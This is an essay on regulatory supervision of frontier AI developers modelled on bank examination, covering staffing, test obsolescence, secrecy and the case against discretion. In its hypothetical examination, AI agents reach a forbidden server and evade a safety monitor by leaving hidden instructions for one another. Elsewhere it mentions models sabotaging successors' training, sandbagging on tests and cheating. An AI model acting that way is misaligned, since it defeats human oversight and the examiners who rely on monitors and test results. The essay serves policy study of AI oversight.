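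| Private evaluators | Yes, with the developer's consent unless the model is public | No | No |

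## What would examining an AI developer involve, and where does the comparison with banks fail?

No American agency can routinely enter a frontier AI developer's offices, test its models and order repairs. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, an essay for the research organization GovAI, Peter Wills argues that governments should create agencies that can. He traces the approach to bank supervision and describes it as letting officials both gather private information from a company and use their own judgment about how to respond.

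### How Wills would supervise developers

Wills would start with a law that forbids a company from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless it submits to supervision. The company would then report regularly on its work, safety measures and test results. Supervisors could ask for more information, read internal documents, observe meetings and interview employees at any level. At first they might only share good safety practices from one developer with the others. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to a system or, in an extreme case, revoke the company's license.

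He favors this gradual approach because many of the worst risks are still speculative. A detailed rule written today might restrict harmless work and miss the danger, whereas officials who gather information first can decide later how much to intervene. They would also learn about models that a developer uses only internally, which a rule tied to public releases would not cover.

In his full article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that supervision is justified only if no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision could achieve it. He thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions. The history of bank examination is most relevant to the third, because the FDIC has at times had ample legal power but too few examiners and outdated procedures.

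One objection Wills answers is that developers pay far more than governments do, so an agency may end up with staff who cannot challenge the developers. He replies that talented people may accept less money for the chance to serve the public and make important decisions. The British AI Security Institute has hired more than 100 technical staff, which partly supports him, but it paid well above normal civil service rates.

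Another objection is that an agency created to prevent catastrophes will gradually take on other problems and burden companies with them. Wills would limit the agency to the developers of the most capable systems and to the most serious risks. Banks' complaints about findings on minor procedural matters suggest that, even with a clear mandate, somebody has to check how examiners spend their time.

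Supervisors could also leak secrets or have them stolen. Wills calls for strong information security but does not describe it in detail. One part of that security would be examining the most sensitive files on the company's premises.

His answer to the danger of arbitrary decisions is the least developed of his answers. He concedes that wide discretion strains the rule of law and can leave companies unsure how to comply, and relies on careful design and good hiring to limit the damage.

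### Following one company all year

Under this plan, officials could choose how closely to follow each company. In the most intensive version, called dedicated continuous supervision, a team studies one company throughout the year. The team reads frequent reports, meets managers regularly, asks unscheduled questions and occasionally investigates one subject in depth. Bank regulators already do this at the largest banks. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people exclusively to each of the eight largest bank holding companies.

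The main argument for doing the same with AI is that developers concentrate their safety tests around the release of a new model, when they may already have used it internally for months. During those months the model could sabotage the training of its successor, or somebody could steal it, and an annual examination might miss the whole period. A company can also prepare for a predictable report more easily than for an unexpected question.

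This kind of supervision is expensive, so it makes sense only where accidents would do great harm and there are few companies to supervise. Supervisors do not have to be based inside the company. The American nuclear regulator stations inspectors at power plants because it needs to watch physical equipment, but British bank supervisors mostly work from their own offices. A team supervising an AI developer could do most of its work remotely and visit when it needed to inspect a model directly.

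Even a full-time team can miss a great deal. Employees can settle a sensitive matter in conversation and leave no record. Twenty examiners also cannot read everything a company of thousands produces, so they have to rely partly on the company's summaries. Constant contact also increases the risk of regulatory capture.

A voluntary version began in October 2026, when Anthropic started giving a METR team access similar to its employees' (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic had earlier signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Sizov's report for the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026) says that Anthropic compared the METR arrangement to resident examiners at large banks. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams.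 Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

Anthropic had broader rights to remove information from an earlier METR investigation. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share METR's main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers had to trust METR's judgment. A public supervisor would also keep such evidence confidential, but unlike METR, it would have auditors who could check its files and the power to order the company to fix a problem.

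### Supervising companies rather than models

A law also has to define who must submit to examination. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that regulation should apply to large AI developers rather than to particular models. They suggest, as an illustration, covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year or plans to spend that much in the current one.

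Most earlier proposals, including the 2024 California bill SB 1047, instead covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. At about the same time, OpenAI released o1 and the smaller o1-mini, which gave better answers by reasoning for longer first. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini was almost certainly below the bill's threshold, yet it could outperform many frontier models in coding and mathematics.

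Computing power is also hard to count. A developer may use one model to generate training material for another, or restart a failed training run from an earlier point. Lawmakers would have to decide whether all that computing counts, and developers would have a reason to keep their totals just below the limit. Officials can track annual spending more easily, and the list of top-spending companies changes more slowly than the list of models.

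Some dangers do not come from any single model. A foreign government might steal an algorithm, an employee might sabotage a safety system, or managers might quietly abolish the committee meant to stop them from taking risks. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, for instance if one is a skilled autonomous agent and the other, though weaker, can explain how to make a biological weapon. An examiner responsible for the whole company could consider all of these dangers.

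Ball and Ramakrishnan compare banks with drug companies to explain the choice. A regulator can approve a drug as a product because the drug usually does not become riskier after it leaves the factory. A bank's services depend on how the bank runs from day to day, so a process failure can make a safe service dangerous overnight. AI models that developers keep running and modifying are more like the bank's services.

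A developer could split its spending among several subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. Banking law already treats companies under common control as related, and there are so few frontier developers that the split would be easy to notice. A harder problem is that dangerous abilities may spread to cheaper models made by companies below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this, though they recommend investing heavily in defending critical infrastructure. Supervising the largest developers could therefore give the public early warning of new dangers without containing them for long.

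Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on what covered companies should have to do, and mention possibilities from simple disclosure to oversight as intensive as a nuclear plant's. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes an intermediate approach in which the government would examine developers and accredit private firms to verify their work. Developers would choose some verifiers, but in the plan's final phase the government would assign one for each type of risk. Developers would also report every quarter on how far AI had automated their research.

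### A hypothetical examination

Suppose an agency examines a developer whose AI agents write and run most of its research code. An agent with that much access might copy files it should not touch, or reach the internet without permission. The developer therefore uses a monitoring program that reads the agents' actions and alerts staff to suspicious ones. Each step of the examination would combine set procedures with judgment:

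| Step | What the agency can fix in advance | What examiners have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | A list of all models, including unreleased ones, and all incidents since the last visit | Which systems deserve close study |
| Documents | A standard request for raw test results, access lists and alert records | What is missing, and whether the results support the company's conclusions |
| Interviews | Which employees to see, without their managers | What to ask next, and whether an explanation makes sense |
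| Independent tests | A common set of tests for every developer | Which new tests to add, and what a pass or failure means |
| Finding | The format, the company's right to reply and a senior colleague's review | How serious the weakness is and how quickly it needs fixing |
| Follow-up | A deadline and a repeat test | Whether the repair will work for the next model |

The list of incidents shows that an agent recently reached a server it was not supposed to use. The developer considers this minor, but its newest model works unsupervised for much longer than the previous one did. The examiners decide to study the monitoring program closely and spend less time on customer accounts, where little has changed.

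The examiners ask for the monitor's alert records and all its test results, including those from failed and abandoned tests. A set questionnaire can help with facts that only the company knows, such as whether it trained a model on the test questions. METR used one in 2025 when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers to this "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading. The answers still came from OpenAI, so the method has the same weakness as a bank's questionnaire. In the hypothetical case, the examiners notice that alerts fell by half in a month when the agents' workload doubled, which the questionnaire does not cover.

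An engineer might tell an examiner that the team turned off one type of alert because it kept going off for harmless reasons. This may have been sensible, since staff who receive hundreds of false alarms may ignore a real one. To judge the decision, the examiner needs to know what the alert detected and whether anything else would detect it.

The examiners then test the monitor themselves. They have agents attempt 50 forbidden actions in an isolated copy of the system and count how many the monitor reports. METR has adversarially tested the internal monitoring systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so outsiders can do this sort of work. But with only 50 attempts, even a monitor that reported every one might miss up to about 6 percent of similar actions, at the 95 percent confidence level. It might miss a much larger share of the kinds of actions that nobody thought to test.

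In this case the monitor misses 8 of the 50, all involving one agent leaving hidden instructions in a file for another to read. An agent that used this method might escape the monitor almost every time, so the overall failure rate of 16 percent could understate the problem. The examiners issue a finding with the test results, the potential harm and a 30-day deadline. They also have to decide whether the developer should restrict its agents in the meantime, though doing so could slow much of its research.

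Competent reviewers can disagree with a company about such conclusions even after seeing the same evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. An examiner in METR's position would have to decide whether to demand extra precautions on that basis. A rule could require them automatically, but the company might then have a reason to set its threshold higher.

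After 30 days, the examiners repeat the eight failed tests and add 20 new versions, in case the developer has only taught the monitor to recognize the originals. They test the monitor again when the next model arrives, because a more capable agent may find another way to hide its instructions.

### Calculation 1: how many examiners would five developers need?

In 2015 the OCC had just over two resident IT specialists for each of its largest banks, and it might send about 15 IT examiners to a single large examination. The same figures for five AI developers would give:

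- Residents only: 2.1 × 5, or about 11 people.
- Residents plus one visiting team: 11 + 13, or about 24 people, if the two residents at each company join the 13 visitors to make a team of 15.
- A full team at every developer at once: 15 × 5, or 75 people.

With 24 people, the visiting team could spend about ten weeks a year at each developer. That is long compared with a visit to a small bank, but the team would be away from each developer for most of the year.

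Even 24 is only a rough minimum. IT specialists cover one part of a bank examination while others look at loans, capital and management, but technology would be most of the examination at an AI developer. The agency would need people who understand how models learn, as well as specialists in computer security and biological weapons, and one person can rarely do all three jobs. It would also need replacements for people who left and for those who could not examine a former employer. There is also no evidence that the OCC's ratio was enough for banks.

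Good access does not remove the need for these people. Discussing METR's six researchers at Anthropic, Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

### Calculation 2: how quickly would a work program go out of date?

The agencies behind InTREx, the work program for bank IT examinations, aim to review it at least every three years. METR tracks AI progress by models' time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's original plot showed time horizons doubling every four months, and its November 2026 update found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows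 AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. If the four-month pace continued through one review cycle:

- 36 months ÷ 4 months = 9 doublings.
- 2<sup>9</sup> = 512, or growth to about 500 times the starting length.

The exact growth figure is sensitive to small errors in the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that different assumptions changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent. A 10 percent change in either direction would put growth over three years anywhere from about 290 to 1,000 times.

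A time horizon 500 times as long also does not mean that a model is 500 times as capable or dangerous. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 26 models on 228 tasks and found that equal multiples can represent very different amounts of progress. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for the models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

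Progress in ordinary work may also be slower. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark estimates with data that OpenAI and Google had published about their internal use of AI. The benchmark estimates for the length of tasks that models completed 80 percent of the time were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied.

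A three-year cycle would be too slow even if Naam is right. If the time horizon doubled only once a year, it would grow eightfold between reviews. At METR's pace, it would grow about threefold in six months and less than twofold in three months. An agency could therefore review its required tests every quarter and review stable procedures, such as how to write a finding, less often.

### Few companies and little history

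The comparison with banks is weaker because bank supervisors have thousands of banks to compare, while a frontier AI agency would have perhaps five developers. The agency could not easily tell whether an unusual practice was a mistake or just one company's style. If it told a developer that everyone else used a certain safeguard, it might reveal a competitor's secret. But having few companies also makes close supervision affordable and strengthens the case for specialists.

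An AI agency could fairly easily copy the horizontal examination, in which bank supervisors study the same subject at several firms at once. Bank supervisors relied more on these examinations after the 2008 crisis. An AI agency could give every developer the same monitoring test in the same month. METR has already tried out risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so at least one organization has seen how several developers work.

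A more serious difference is that AI developers have no long record of losses. Researchers can check whether a poor bank rating predicts failure because many banks have failed. Nobody can yet say how often a developer with a weak safety program causes a disaster. An agency could learn something from minor incidents, such as AI agents exceeding their instructions. Sizov says such incidents came to light every week or two in the fall of 2026. But a company that looks harder for incidents will find more of them, and frequent small accidents may have different causes from rare large ones.

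Banks and their supervisors also agree on capital as a measure of a bank's strength. The measure is imperfect, as Silicon Valley Bank's unreported bond losses showed, but both can at least calculate the same number and argue about how to value the bonds. There is no comparable number for an AI developer's safety. One model may score higher than another on a test without anyone knowing whether the difference matters outside the test.

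The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) described OpenAI's plan for federal oversight as a sequence rather than a list of duties, because requirements such as audits and comparable reports depend on earlier work. An AI agency could not adopt a 1 to 5 rating and expect it to mean what a bank's rating means. For its first few years, it would do better to publish specific results, such as the share of planted misbehavior that a monitor caught, and to hire people who can explain the limits of those results.

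### Misleading tests, secrecy and lasting harm

An AI model might recognize a test and behave differently in it, either by hiding an ability or by following rules that it would otherwise break. A bank's staff may also perform better when an examiner is watching, but its backup system works the same either way. This difference weakens the comparison with the year 2000 work, in which a generalist could see whether a payment had gone through correctly.

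It also strengthens the case for skilled staff, who can look for signs of deception. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it had an AI system review the model's reasoning, partly to check whether the model was deliberately underperforming, which an examiner could not have checked from the test scores alone. METR concluded that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, but expected that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

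Secrecy would be stricter than in banking. Anthropic told METR that it made redactions to remove information that could help other developers progress faster. Some results could also help a foreign government or someone trying to make a weapon. Examiners might therefore need security clearances, which would slow hiring and exclude many foreign researchers.

Auditors can read confidential bank examination files. If an AI agency's auditors lacked clearance, the agency could repeat the same mistakes for years without the public learning of them. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wants Congress to see METR's full report on Anthropic, by subpoena if necessary. Giving a few cleared auditors regular access would be more dependable than seeking access only when a dispute arises.

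Governments can also repair much of the damage from a bank failure. The insurance fund repays depositors, and a central bank can lend to a solvent bank overnight, as the Federal Reserve did for the Bank of New York in 1985. But no one can recall a stolen AI model after thieves have copied it widely. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) warned that the spread of a model's capabilities is hard to stop.

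Bank supervisors have often improved their methods after a failure. An agency overseeing AI developers might not get a second chance after the worst kind of accident, so it would sometimes have to act before it had proof. This is a strong reason to want experienced examiners, who would have to distinguish real warnings from false ones on little evidence. Acting without proof also gives officials more room to be wrong, and a mistaken order could delay a valuable product or a better defense against attackers.

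### Could AI do some of the examining?

Examiners of AI developers would have better tools than bank examiners had for most of the past 50 years. Suppose a developer's agents produce a million records of their work in a month. An examiner who reads 100 each working day would need about 40 years to read them all. If an AI system picked out the most suspicious 0.1 percent, the examiner could read those 1,000 in two weeks. METR's automated review of GPT-5's reasoning found many cases of the model cheating, which suggests that such searches can be useful.

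Models are less useful for deciding what to look for. In METR's November study, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. Models learn most easily from tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as coding and mathematics. So, at least for now, examiners would still have to choose the questions and judge how important the answers are.

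An agency that used AI in this way might also come to depend on the companies it examined, since they make the best models. A developer's own model might overlook faults it shares with the model under examination. The agency could reduce this risk by running models from several companies on its own computers. It could also add known problems to the records and count how many each model missed. It would still need skilled people to investigate the misses, so AI tools seem more likely to help a skilled team examine more than to replace it.

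### The case against discretion

Skeptics of supervision object to officials' discretion, so better staff or tools would not satisfy them. They argue that a company should know in advance what the law requires. If an examiner can object to practices that no rule mentions, officials can punish a company that criticizes the government or go easy on one with powerful friends. A company may hesitate to appeal a decision by an agency that will examine it again next year. Because most supervision happens in private, the public and competitors cannot see whether officials treat companies alike.

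ARI says that the Trump administration regularly prevents developers from releasing frontier models, without specifying its criteria. ARI supports more federal oversight, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the dangers of government power. A future administration could misuse a permanent agency in the same way, with far more inside information about each company.

Officials may also take too long to approve models, because everyone would know if an approved model caused a disaster, but few people would notice that a useful product arrived a year late. Large developers can afford lawyers and compliance staff to deal with the delays, but a smaller competitor may not be able to. Over time the agency may become lenient toward the companies it knows and strict with newcomers.

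Skeptics can also cite the record of bank supervision, including the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank and the lack of evidence that IT examinations reduce the damage from cyberattacks. If supervisors struggle with banking, which has agreed measures and a long history, there is little reason to expect them to do better with frontier AI, which lacks both.

Governments have other options, including clear rules, public disclosure and lawsuits. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) discusses registering frontier models and creating "regulatory markets", in which private regulators compete to oversee companies under government supervision. Some proposals would make these markets voluntary and protect developers who joined from certain lawsuits. By Wills's own standard, supervision is justified only where no other approach would work. California's law is less than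 a year old and New York's has not taken effect, so it is too early to know whether they will work.

This last argument is a good reason not to give a new agency every power at once, but a weaker reason to deny it inside information, because the government needs that information to tell whether the alternatives are working. The alternatives also have weaknesses: a lawsuit usually comes after the harm, private regulators need a public body able to judge their work, and a fixed rule may miss another model like o1-mini. Officials can already use export controls to stop a model, so rejecting supervision would not free the industry from government discretion.

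A reasonable compromise is to give examiners wide freedom to ask questions but much less freedom to issue orders. They could investigate any serious risk within the agency's mandate. To restrict a model, the agency would have to cite a published standard, give written reasons and let the developer appeal quickly to somebody outside the agency. In an emergency, it could act first, but the order would expire within days unless a court extended it. Skeptics could reply that endless questions can wear a company down without any formal order. The agency could partly address this by publishing how many hours of staff time it demanded from each developer and requiring a senior official to approve demands above a set limit.
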